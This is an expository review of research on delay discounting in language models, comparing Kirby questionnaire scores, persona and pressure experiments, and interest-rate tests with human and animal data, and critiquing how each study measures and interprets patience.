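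The students may have read "10 seconds" and "10 days" as just "10". Lukinova and colleagues tested a milder version of this idea by offering 16 people delays in days and in weeks. The discount rates were similar once converted into the same unit and correlated at 0.92, so these people did not ignore the units. But converting weeks into days is easier than converting days into seconds. Lukinova and colleagues favour the explanation that people judge a delay against others they have recently seen. Consistent with this, the students were more willing to wait in the first few trials with delays in seconds than in later ones, as if those waits still seemed short compared with days.

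A more recent experiment found no agreement between people's choices about experienced and described delays. In *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, George, Moll and colleagues (2026) gave 226 people 12 hypothetical choices and a task with real waits, in which they chose between 2 to 8 points after one second and 12 points after 2 to 16 seconds. The two measures correlated at −0.05, and the data ruled out a correlation stronger than 0.20 in either direction.

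One possible reason is that people treated the waiting task as a game to be won. George and colleagues acknowledge that such a task has a best strategy, so it may measure performance more than preference. But they note that participants traded points against time in widely different ways, although nearly all understood the options. The two studies also used different tasks. Lukinova's team used at least 160 trials per task and similar coins and screens, while George's team compared a points game with a short survey. Tasks with experienced delays and tasks with described delays can evidently rank people similarly under favourable conditions, but may not always do so.

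### Three tests for a new kind of respondent

To interpret an animal's k as a measure of patience, researchers need to know whether the animal understands the options, whether it experiences the delay, and whether another task gives a similar result. The same questions apply to a language model that answers the Kirby questionnaire.

Animal researchers usually check that their subjects understand the task before measuring discounting. The lemurs in *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* had to show that they preferred half a grape to a sixteenth when neither involved a wait. They then learned the delays in eight trials that offered one option at a time. George and colleagues included trials in which the options differed only in points or only in delay. Kirby's 27 items include no such checks, but a researcher can add them to a text questionnaire, for example by offering $55 today or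 $55 next month. Passing these items is necessary but may not be enough to show understanding. The choices of Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys clearly depended on both amount and delay, yet monkeys in such tasks still seem to misjudge the pause. A model may likewise compare sums and dates correctly while misunderstanding what the choice is for.

The questionnaire can't meet the requirement that the respondent experience the delay. People who fill it in can draw on past waits, but for a model the delay is only words in the prompt. An experimenter could give a software agent a limited number of steps and make waiting use some of them up, so that it loses something by waiting. This task would be closer to a rat's than to Kirby's questionnaire, and Lukinova's results give no reason to expect a k measured in steps to convert into one measured in days.

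A model's questionnaire answers may agree with its behavior on another task, but showing this requires running that task. A second list of money questions would be a poor check, because a model could answer both lists the same way just because their wording is similar. Sequential search, in which a model decides when to stop looking for something better, is closer to the monkeys' foraging. The researcher would have to use each model's k to predict its search behavior before running the task, as Blanchard and Hayden did with their monkeys, and compare that prediction with one that involves no discounting.

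## The Kirby questionnaire given to language models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the MCQ-27 to two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They also report one score each for Claude and Gemini, but don't state which versions they used or whether the prompt included a persona. On the standard questionnaire, the models discounted money three to eight times less steeply than people. The Qwen models did not show the same apparent patience when the researchers questioned them in other ways.

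### Two personas, two ways of answering

Both Qwen models answered as human personas set by the prompt. The default persona was "a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances". The other was a 36-year-old with a high-school education who had used heroin regularly for about eight years. This person was in an outpatient treatment programme and received counselling and buprenorphine, a medication for opioid dependence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues modelled these details on the heroin users in the 1999 study, who on average were 36.3 years old and had used heroin for 8.4 years.

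The default score therefore comes from a model playing an employed adult. Someone with a steady income has less need of cash today, so a low k would be a reasonable portrayal, whatever the model itself might "prefer". Unlike the default persona, the heroin-user persona mentions schooling and treatment but no job, so any of these differences, and not only heroin use, could explain a difference in scores.

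Each model answered in two modes. In direct mode it replied with one word, "now" or "later". In chain-of-thought mode it reasoned briefly before answering, with a limit of 200 tokens for the whole response. The two models, two personas and two modes made eight conditions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so each prompt had one fixed answer.

They scored the questionnaire with the lookup method but fitted one k to all 27 answers instead of one per band. The table shows the results in direct mode, with the human figures they took from the 1999 study. The third and fourth columns follow from k and the tie-points in the PhenX Toolkit.

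| Respondent | k | Simple interest per year | "Now" answers that k predicts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, default persona | 0.0016 | 58% | 9 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin persona | 0.0025 | 91% | 10 or 11 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, default persona | 0.0025 | 91% | 10 or 11 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin persona | 0.0041 | 150% | 12 | 85% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 58% | 9 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 58% | 9 | 93% |
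| Human controls | 0.013 | 475% | 15 | 96% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 913% | 18 | 94% |

### What the scores amount to

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call a k of 0.0016 "extreme patience", which is accurate only in comparison with other people who have taken the questionnaire. The same k is high for an investor. A respondent with this k takes $67 today over $75 in 119 days, turning down a return of 37% a year.

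The gap between models and people is also smaller in answers than in k. A person with the controls' k of 0.013 chooses "now" on 15 of the 27 questions, while the models' k values correspond to between 9 and 12 such choices. The "three to eight times" difference in k therefore comes from three to six answers. Some of these could reflect how a model reads a question. For instance, a respondent who ignores the delay and waits for any sum at least 20% larger also gets a k of 0.0016, with perfect consistency.

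The models answered more consistently than chance. A consistency of 93% means that 25 of 27 answers agree with the assigned k, and 85% means 23, while random answers average about 64% under this kind of scoring. It is harder to judge whether the models were less consistent than people, because the human figures may come from the usual band-by-band scoring, which is more lenient. A model with a magnitude effect could be perfectly consistent within each band and still score 93% when one k has to fit all 27 answers.

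Claude, Gemini and the default Qwen3-8B have the same k and the same consistency score. These matches don't show that the models agree closely, because the scoring has few possible values in that range and the models may have given their two inconsistent answers to different questions.

### Does the heroin persona work?

The heroin persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare this increase with the twofold difference between heroin users and controls, which is similar in size. For the 8B model, however, it is the smallest increase the test could have detected, because k rose from 0.0016 to 0.0025, the next value the stated procedure can assign.

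In both models, the two scores imply patterns that differ on just one or two questions. The actual number of changed answers could be larger, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Either way, two to four answers in each condition don't fit the assigned k at all, which is at least as many as the persona appears to have moved. (The 4B model's 0.0041 is also slightly odd, because the nearest midpoint between two tie-points is 0.0039. The researchers may have handled ties in some way that they don't describe.)

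The human difference is also about two answers, but it is an average over 56 heroin users and 60 controls, so individual quirks largely cancel. The comparison between personas rests on one fixed set of answers per condition. A slight rewording of either prompt might have changed one answer and removed the effect, and greedy decoding doesn't show how likely that was. The 4B model with the default persona also has the same score as the 8B model with the heroin persona, so changing the model made as much difference as changing the persona.

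To show that a persona reproduces addiction-related discounting, researchers would need to test many versions of each prompt, including ones that describe a patient with a job and an unemployed person who has never used drugs, and check that heroin use shifts the answers in all of them.

### Searching for the sum that changes the answer

The standard questionnaire only records whether a respondent accepts each offer, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues added what they call a decision-boundary method to find the delayed sum at which the model changes its answer. For each item, they keep the immediate sum and the delay fixed and vary the delayed sum up to 20 times the immediate one.

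Take the choice between $55 today and a larger sum in 61 days. If the search covers $55 to $1,100, it starts near the middle, at about $577. If the model answers "later", the program tries a smaller sum, about $316, and if it answers "now", a larger one. Each answer halves the remaining range, so about ten questions are enough to find two sums a dollar apart with different answers. Suppose the model takes the $55 when the alternative is $115 but waits for $116. The boundary k is then

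k = (116/55 − 1) / 61 = 0.018

If the model never changes its answer, the researchers record "no boundary found". They interpret this as extreme present bias.

| Model and persona | Mode | Items with a boundary | Mean k | Median k | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, default | direct | 26 of 27 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.657 |
| 4B, heroin | direct | 24 of 27 | 0.088 | 0.033 | 1.249 |
| 4B, default | chain of thought | 10 of 27 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
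| 4B, heroin | chain of thought | 3 of 27 | 0.226 | 0.117 | 0.511 |
| 8B, default | direct | 8 of 27 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.222 |
| 8B, heroin | direct | 9 of 27 | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| 8B, default | chain of thought | 12 of 27 | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.269 |
| 8B, heroin | chain of thought | 13 of 27 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.238 |

The first row is the most informative because it covers nearly every item. Its median k of 0.018 is about seven times the 0.0025 that standard scoring gave the same model with the same persona and in the same mode. At a k of 0.0025, the model should accept $64 in 61 days instead of $55 today, but at 0.018 it should require $116.

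The two figures are arithmetically compatible. A model that prefers $54 today to $55 in 117 days may switch to the later payment when it reaches $56, or only when it reaches $168, and the questionnaire can't distinguish these cases. Standard scoring assumes that one k applies to every item. The main advantage of the boundary search is that it can test this assumption.

For comparison, the following table applies the search to two simple rules, recording the lowest whole-dollar sum for which each rule would wait.

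| Chooser | Median boundary k | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0035 | 0.013 |
| Waits for at least 20% more, whatever the delay | 0.0033 | 0.0085 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-4B, default persona, direct | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.657 |

Rounding to whole dollars makes even the perfect discounter's values vary a little, because a dollar is a large step when the immediate sum is $11. But neither rounding nor the 20% rule can produce a spread close to the model's. On this evidence, Qwen3-4B responds to the size of the delayed sum, since its answer changed on 26 of 27 items, but its answers don't follow one discount rate. The 0.0025 from the standard questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to its choices when offered other amounts.

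### Weaker arguments from the same data

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also argue that a model lacks a coherent preference if a one-dollar change reverses its decision. This doesn't follow, because anyone who always chooses the option they value more will switch at some amount. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.01 takes $55 today over $88 in 61 days but waits for $89. Greedy decoding makes sharp reversals even less surprising, because the answer changes as soon as the probability of "later" exceeds that of "now", however gradually it rises.

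They also report that the models' discount rates often differed from "theoretical indifference points" by a factor of 100 to 400. Their definitions suggest that these points are the items' tie-points. If so, a large difference doesn't indicate inconsistency, because a respondent's boundary should match her own k, not the item's. The average human control, with a k of 0.013, would differ from the lowest tie-points by a factor of 82, and the average heroin patient by a factor of 158. A better test of consistency is how much one respondent's boundaries differ from one another, and the 4B model does badly on that test.

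The search relies on a model changing its answer only once as the delayed sum rises. If the model answers "later" at $100, "now" at $200 and "later" again at $300, the program will find one of the reversals and miss the others. In the $55 example, it tries about ten of more than 1,000 possible sums, so it is unlikely to detect the extra reversals.

*Sparks of Rationality* describes a similar money test that doesn't depend on a search. It pairs each of three delayed sums (about $25, $55 and $85) with 14 immediate sums and estimates how the probability of waiting changes with the delay and the premium. For most of the models, including several that reasoned before answering, the estimates did not show the steady pattern that discounting predicts. A grid like this takes more questions than a search but can reveal repeated switches between the immediate and delayed sums.

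### What "no boundary found" can mean

The search finds no boundary if a model still answers "now" when the delayed sum is 20 times the immediate one, or if it answers "later" at every sum, even when waiting earns nothing. The count in the table combines these two opposite behaviours.

The second kind evidently occurred. In chain-of-thought mode with the heroin persona, Qwen3-8B chose "later" on 22 of the 27 original questions and "now" on only five, yet 14 items had no boundary. The model had therefore agreed to wait for the original sum on at least nine of those 14, so those items can't be refusals to wait for any amount. In one exchange, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

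The same reasoning applies to the 8B model in direct mode with the default persona. Its standard score allows at most 11 "now" answers, nine that the score predicts and two exceptions, but 19 items had no boundary. The model had therefore chosen to wait on at least eight of those 19, which extreme present bias can't explain. Either the model would have waited for almost any sum on those items, or its answers did not change in an orderly way.

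The k implied by a true refusal at 20 times the immediate sum also depends on the delay. Over 7 days, a refusal implies a k above 2.7, but over 186 days it implies only a k above 0.10. A person with a k of 0.2, within the questionnaire's range, would refuse this offer on all nine items with delays of more than 95 days. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe such refusals as an infinite effective k, but an impatient person with a finite k would also refuse at the long delays.

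The averages in the table are hard to compare because they leave out every item without a boundary. An item on which the model refuses every offer, for example, drops out of the average instead of raising it. The 4B model's mean k fell from 0.076 in direct mode to 0.043 with chain of thought, but the number of boundaries also fell, from 26 to 10, so the lower mean does not show that reasoning made the model more patient. The mean of 0.226 for the 4B heroin persona with chain of thought comes from only three items.

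The researchers could fix these problems without new experiments by reporting separately how often the model always answered "now" and how often it always answered "later". Until then, the rise in the 8B model's boundaries from 8 to 12 with chain of thought is weak support for their view that the larger model weighs tradeoffs more carefully.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

The written reasoning is stronger evidence that something is wrong. With the default persona and chain of thought, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later offer was only $85, it had mentioned inflation and missed opportunities. No plausible inflation rate would make $31 today worth more than $620 in a week, so the model seems to have applied a familiar phrase about money without checking the numbers. With the heroin persona, it chose $20 today over $400 in a week and gave no reason.

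Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that chain of thought amplifies present bias in the 4B model. The refusals show that the model chose the immediate money more rigidly when it reasoned first, but these questions can't separate present bias from very steep discounting or from a habit of answering "now".

On some questions the model's reasoning supported one option but its final answer was the other. When the 4B model played the heroin user, it gave reasons for preferring $14 today to $280 in 19 days, then answered "later". Another item offered $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days. The model answered "now" when the later sum was $924 and "later" when it was $925, but gave nearly the same argument for taking the money today both times. Switching to "later" as the later sum grows is not a problem in itself, but the argument gives no reason for the switch.

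This affects the scores because the program records only the final word. The reversal at $925 gives a k of 0.117, the table's median for that condition. If the program had scored the reasoning instead, it would have recorded a refusal at $925, and the condition would have had at most two boundaries.

### The heroin user who waits

The 8B model's heroin persona gave 22 "later" answers and was more patient than any real group in the 1999 study. In its reasoning, it mentioned building better habits and staying focused on recovery. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model drew on texts about addiction treatment, which recommend self-control, and so portrayed an ideal patient rather than a typical one.

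That is plausible, and the prompt may have encouraged it by mentioning counselling and medication. The portrayal is still wrong, because the real heroin users were also in treatment and discounted steeply. Researchers could easily test the explanation by removing the sentence about treatment to see whether the patience disappears, or by keeping that sentence and removing the mention of heroin.

The persona was also not consistently patient. It chose to wait 117 days for no extra money, but it took $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days, saying that it needed money for drugs and that it wanted to avoid relapse. The first choice requires a discount rate k of zero or less and the second a k above 0.2, so no single rate produces both. The model was apparently continuing two different stories about addiction, one about recovery and one about craving, and the wording of the question may have determined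 which.

The direct answers are misleading for anyone who wants to use models in place of patients. They showed a modest rise in k with the heroin persona, close to what a clinician would expect. But when the 8B model reasoned first, it chose to wait on most questions, which a researcher who had tried only direct mode would have had no reason to suspect.

### Seven newer models, with and without pressure

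A second team, Ozer and Nti (2026), has since given the MCQ-27 to much larger models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wanted to know whether pressure makes models more impulsive, much as criminologists have argued that strain makes people more likely to break rules. They tested Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

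Their design avoids several weaknesses of the first study. Each model answered the questionnaire 30 times in each of five conditions, with no system prompt and at the provider's default temperature. The items appeared in random order. The immediate reward was option A in half of the runs and option B in the other half. Half of the runs also used sums 1.3 times the originals, which leaves the tie-points unchanged but makes it harder for a model to repeat answers from its training data.

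Without any pressure, the models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006, or about 11% to 219% a year. All the medians are below the human controls' 0.013, so results from two teams now support the broad finding that models score as more patient than people. But the highest median is 20 times the lowest, a far wider gap than the one between heroin users and controls, so there is no single k for language models to compare with the human one. The human figure itself comes from only 60 people in one 1999 study.

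Ozer and Nti then added different kinds of pressure. The table below converts their results into questionnaire answers, based on k rising about 2.5-fold for every three items.

| Comparison | Change in k | 95% confidence interval | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of repeated failure and criticism, new conversation | 1.4-fold | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1 answer |
| Request to imagine being under pressure, new conversation | 2.8-fold | 2.21 to 3.56 | 3 answers |
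| The same request after a first round of answers | 12.6-fold | 9.73 to 16.56 | 8 answers |

The first effect is probably not real. When Ozer and Nti excluded runs in which a model gave the same letter for all 27 items, the effect shrank to 1.11-fold, with an interval that includes no change. A run with only one letter looks like a consistent preference, with the lowest or highest possible k depending on which option was A. The exclusion also removes runs in which a model truly prefers to wait every time, because those answers share one letter too. The researchers varied which option was A, so they could distinguish the two cases by checking whether a model's letter changed with the position of the later reward.

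Asking the models to imagine pressure had a clearer effect in new conversations, but only on four of the seven. It had no effect on GPT-5.6, Kimi or Claude Sonnet.

The third result is the most useful for interpreting k. When the request followed a first round of answers, 87% of 209 conversations shifted towards the immediate reward and 1.4% shifted the other way. The effect was 4.5 times as large as that of the same sentence in a new conversation. Ozer and Nti conclude that most of this effect is a response to a conversational cue, because a model responds to a repeated question as if it were a request for a different answer.

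In an earlier pilot, the follow-up asked the model to think that it was under pressure and to give "honest responses for the same questions". This wording implies that the first answers were not honest, and in a new conversation "the same questions" refers to nothing. The experiment lacks a neutral repeat, in which the model answers the questionnaire again without any mention of pressure or honesty, so we can't tell how much of the 12.6-fold rise comes from repetition and how much from the hint that something was wrong with the first answers.

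First-round answers in the two-part conversations did not differ detectably from answers in the separate baseline runs (p = 0.69), which suggests that the scores are repeatable when the prompt stays the same. Models may therefore give stable averages under one prompt and very different averages after one more sentence. People in the human retest studies were not given such a sentence between tests, so the retest correlations don't show that people are more stable than models.

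The pilot also produced the clearest example of a score at the bottom of the scale. Qwen chose the later reward on all 27 items and explained that an AI has no immediate financial need and no subjective time preference. After the follow-up, it chose the immediate reward on 21 items. If those were the 21 that reward waiting least, its k rose 400-fold, from 0.00016 to about 0.064. This was one conversation in a consumer chat service with unknown settings, and Ozer and Nti treat the pilot only as a source of hypotheses. Still, Qwen's first explanation fits the score better than "extreme patience" does, because a respondent with no reason to prefer one date to another should take the larger sum.

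Neither team repeated the other's work. Their studies have no identifiable model in common, and Ozer and Nti used neither the heroin persona nor the boundary search. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave validation in other model families to future work. A direct replication could run on a laptop, since the two Qwen models are small and freely available. The most useful version would include a condition without a persona, test several wordings of each prompt, and record the probability of each answer as well as the answer itself.

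## Other now-or-later money tests of language models

Language models score as more patient than people on the Kirby questionnaire. Researchers using other choices between money now and money later have often found models less patient than people, or found that they discount future money at about the rate of return on an ordinary investment. The tests differ in the sums and delays used, the task given to the model, and the method for calculating a discount rate from the answers.

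### Early tests found impatient models

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, which first appeared in 2023, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. They asked the questions in several languages, including German and Mandarin. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier payment, however large the later one was. A model that follows this rule has no indifference point, so no discount rate describes its choices. GPT-4 took the sums into account but was less patient than people.

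Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. They copied Rachlin and colleagues' design for human participants, in which a player chooses between an immediate sum of up to $1,000 and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Each model answered 217 versions of the question, 100 times per version, at a temperature of 1.

For each delay, Ross and colleagues treated the immediate sum that a model chose over the delayed $1,000 half the time as the present value of that $1,000. They then fitted Mazur's hyperbola to these present values across all the delays.

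They did this only for models that passed a competence test, which required valuing the $1,000 less as the delay grew and preferring some money to none. Three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three discounted more steeply than people. The paper's statement that "all LLMs" did so therefore refers to these three models.

The exclusions probably don't explain why the three models that passed the test looked impatient. A model that always takes the immediate option, as GPT-3.5 did in Goli and Singh's work, would choose $0 now over $1,000 later and fail. Leaving out such models makes the remaining group look more patient.

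### The shape of the curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, focused more on the shape of discounting than on its steepness. In their standard prompt, they described two states of the world, asked which one the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For the time test, they offered a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. The smallest sums work as check questions, since few respondents would choose $500 later over $1,000 now.

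For each delay, they estimated the future sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 at 12 months, a dollar in a year is worth 50 cents now. They then fitted a hyperbola and an exponential to the values. The hyperbola matched GPT-4o's choices closely, but the exponential did not. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. A decrease in random error can't explain both changes, because it should improve both fits. However, this trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the main analysis leaves out the rest.

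Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but they don't state a value of k, and the hyperbolic shape of a discount curve isn't enough to support that conclusion. Suppose a hyperbolic and an exponential discounter both value a dollar in 12 months at 50 cents. The hyperbolic one values a dollar in 60 months at 17 cents and the exponential one at 3 cents, so the hyperbolic discounter gives more weight to distant money. But a hyperbolic discounter for whom money loses half its value in one month would value a dollar in 60 months at less than 2 cents.

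In *Sparks of Rationality*, the researchers fitted a logistic regression much like the one that can score the Kirby questionnaire, but with an added constant:

y = b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium

The premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the earlier one, and a higher y means a higher probability of waiting. For an ordinary discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so longer delays require larger premiums.

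Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before answering, required less compensation for longer delays, the opposite of the expected pattern. This happens when b₁ and b₂ have the same sign, meaning that the model became either more willing to wait as the delay grew or less willing to wait as the premium grew. The larger Qwen3-8B required more compensation for longer delays, as expected, but discounted only weakly over short delays.

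The Kirby questionnaire would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because its longest delays always come with its smallest premiums.

### Reading off an interest rate

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, report their results as yearly interest rates. They tell the model that it is choosing for a user between $100 now and another sum later, and ask it to explain its decision. The later sum ranges from $100.10 to $105 for a delay of one month, $100.50 to $115 for six months, $101 to $120 for a year and $111 to $250 for five years. Each model answered every question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

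The score is the interest rate whose predictions come closest to these answers. With interest added continuously at 6% a year, $100 grows to $106.18 in a year, so this rate predicts "now" when the later sum is $106 and "later" when it is $107. But a real model might wait for $106 in eight of its 20 runs. Fish and colleagues tried every rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1 percentage points and measured how far each rate's predictions were from the observed choices. The reliability score is 1 minus the smallest distance.

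If the distance is an average over the sums, a model that answers at random has a reliability of about 0.5, because it chooses to wait half the time whatever the offer, so every prediction is off by 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.80 would then be 60% of the way from random to perfect.

Fish and colleagues also tested competence by adding to the prompt that the user wants decisions consistent with a stated interest rate, between 1% and 20%. The offers were just above and just below the amount that would make the two options equal at that rate. The fifteen models tested chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time, so an odd score on the main test is unlikely to come from arithmetic errors.

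| Model | Implied yearly rate | Reliability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

This table shows the highest and lowest rates among all 16 models. Fish and colleagues conclude that the models have coherent preferences about time. The scores are good evidence that each model applies a fairly steady rule, but the rule need not be a preference. An accountant can consistently discount her clients' cash flows at 5%, regardless of how she feels about waiting. The competence check shows that the models can compare an offer with a given interest rate. When the prompt gives no rate, they may use a typical one from their training data.

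Fish and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the prompt by giving the user one of 36 names and repeating the test with six models. Differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in scores, while the names accounted for about 0.3% and had no significant effect. The result is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding, because a user's name gives little reason to change the answer.

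### A charge for waiting at all

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the least patient model at short delays. Its implied rate was 24.8% a year for a delay of one month, 12.4% for six months, 12.0% for a year and 9.0% for five years. (The first figure is above the 20% at which the stated search ends, so the researchers must have used a wider range for the separate delays.)

In one of its 20 answers to that question, the model chose $100 now over $105 in a month, although waiting would have earned a return of about 60% a year. It said that the user might need the cash or forget to claim the money later, that the payer might default, and that $5 was too little for the trouble of keeping track of it. Reasons like these also make a person's k a poor measure of time preference.

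The last reason is a fixed cost, which raises the implied rate most at short delays. Fish and colleagues suggest that this may explain the high one-month rates, and mention hyperbolic discounting, which Mazeika's team proposed, as an alternative. Gemini's four rates fit the fixed cost better. Someone who discounts at a constant 8.8% a year and also wants $1.50 for the bother of waiting would have implied rates of 27%, 12%, 10% and 9%, close to Gemini's. Hyperbolic discounting with a k of 12.5% a year gives 12%, 12%, 12% and 10%, which is close at the longer delays but only about half of Gemini's rate at the shortest.

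The fixed-cost rule has an advantage in fitting only four points because it has two adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has one. A better test would multiply all the sums by ten. If Gemini's choices reflect a fixed $1.50 cost for any delay, its one-month rate should drop from about 25% to about 11%, because $1.50 is small relative to $1,000. If it discounts hyperbolically, the rate should stay the same.

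### Twenty cents in four weeks

Mazyaki and colleagues used much smaller sums. In each of their eight questions, the later payment is 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment comes in one week and falls from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model is given the whole list and returns only the number of the first question in which it would choose the later payment.

Both payments are in the future, so present bias can't affect the answer in the standard economic model. If a language model looks impatient on this list, something other than present bias must explain why it chooses the earlier money.

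However, the list measures patience very coarsely. A model that switches at question 2 takes the money now when waiting earns nothing extra, but gives up 19 cents now to get 20 cents three weeks later. This fits any discount rate from 0% to 89% a year, so every model in EconEvals should give the same answer. In the explanations that Mazyaki and colleagues collected, Grok switched at question 2 and mentioned a discount-rate calculation. DeepSeek switched at question 7, which implies a rate between 500% and 620% a year.

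Mazyaki and colleagues mainly tested whether instructions change the answers. They told 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the resulting discount factors. A discount factor is the share of its value that money keeps over the delay. In this test it could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted by nearly that much. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply even when told to be future-oriented.

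The two reasoning models also responded to other instructions, favouring later payments when the prompt told them to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when it placed them in a national disaster. Among the other models, Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial.

A large shift shows that a model can turn an instruction about time into suitable choices. A person could do the same if asked to answer as a future-oriented person would, whatever her own preference. A small shift is harder to interpret, because the model may have a stable preference, ignore the instruction or not understand the list. Mazyaki and colleagues compare GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model to random number generators because their answers were so scattered, which rules out a stable preference in both.

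### One model, three results

Three of these tests included GPT-4o, and its results differed in each. In *Utility Engineering*, its choices follow a smooth hyperbola. In EconEvals, it discounts at 6.7% a year with a reliability of 0.87, and on Mazyaki's list it answers almost at random. The last two tests used the same version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, so a model update can't explain why its answers were steady in one and erratic in the other.

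The first two results also conflict. At a rate of 6% a year, an exponential and a hyperbola are hard to tell apart over five years. If both value a dollar in five years at 74 cents, their values for a dollar in two and a half years differ by only one cent. GPT-4o must have discounted much more steeply in Mazeika's test than in EconEvals, at least over some delays, for the exponential to fit poorly while the hyperbola fits well.

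Differences in the prompts may explain why the results differ. EconEvals has the model choose for a user and write out its reasons, which gives it a chance to calculate the return. *Utility Engineering* asks what the model itself would prefer and accepts a single letter. Mazyaki and colleagues ask only for the number of a question. In one condition they also told the models to think step by step without revealing the steps, but a model with no hidden chain of thought has nowhere to write them. The sums and delays also differ between the three tests, so their results can't show which difference matters.

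### The results as yearly rates

The next table gives the results as yearly rates with continuous compounding, as in EconEvals, so the Kirby questionnaire figures are lower than the simple rates given earlier. The ranges for Grok and DeepSeek each come from a single answer.

| Respondent | Test | 3 weeks | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EconEvals | – | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
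| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | EconEvals | – | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | EconEvals | – | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | EconEvals | – | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | EconEvals | – | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | EconEvals | – | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Grok | Mazyaki's list | 0–89% | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Mazyaki's list | 500–620% | – | – | – | – |
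| Claude and Gemini | Kirby | 57% | 57% | 51% | – | – |
| Human controls (1999) | Kirby | 420% | 400% | 243% | – | – |

Ross's and Mazeika's teams don't report the figures needed for this conversion. Mráz and Shenk asked Qwen3-32B for advice on whether to take $30 to $800 now or up to 100 times as much later, using 12 delays from one hour to ten years. On average across these delays, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one before the model recommended waiting. This average doesn't convert to a single annual rate, because the same ratio would be about 17% a year in simple interest over ten years but about 61,000% a year over one day.

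The 2.67 is better interpreted by comparing it with what other choosers would score on the same questions. An investor who discounts at 5% a year would score about 1.1. The average human control in the 1999 heroin study, with a k of 0.013, would score about 4.2. Qwen3-32B falls between the two. The human figure is only a rough guide, because it applies k to delays up to about 20 times as long as any in the questionnaire.

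The table also shows that a rate from one test doesn't predict the answers on another. All 16 models in EconEvals had six-month rates that imply waiting on at least 24 of Kirby's 27 questions. But the Claude and Gemini models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested had scores that correspond to waiting on only 18. These may have been different versions from the ones in EconEvals, but their rates are at least four times as high as any six-month rate there.

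The two tests are hard to compare partly because the ranges of rates they measure hardly overlap. The average human control would want about $140 in a month to give up $100 now, but EconEvals offers at most $105. That person would take the $100 every time, and the test would show only that their rate is above its upper limit. At the low end, Kirby's questionnaire can't distinguish between rates below 5.8%, where several of the EconEvals models score.

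### Are models more patient than people?

Goli and Singh found models less patient than people, as did Ross's team, while Rios-Sialer's team found them more patient, as did Ozer and Nti. These findings can all be correct, because people have no single discount rate either. The controls in the 1999 study discounted at 475% a year, and the Danish adults at 10% or 28%. A model with a rate of 50% would be far more patient than the controls and less patient than the Danish adults.

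The choice of human comparison probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The design that Ross and colleagues copied uses $1,000 and delays of up to 50 years, and people tend to discount large sums and long delays less steeply. Kirby's smaller sums and shorter delays produce high discount rates in people. If a model's rate depended less on sums and delays than people's does, the same model could look impatient compared with people in the first test and patient in the second. Researchers could check this by giving people and models the same questions from both tests.

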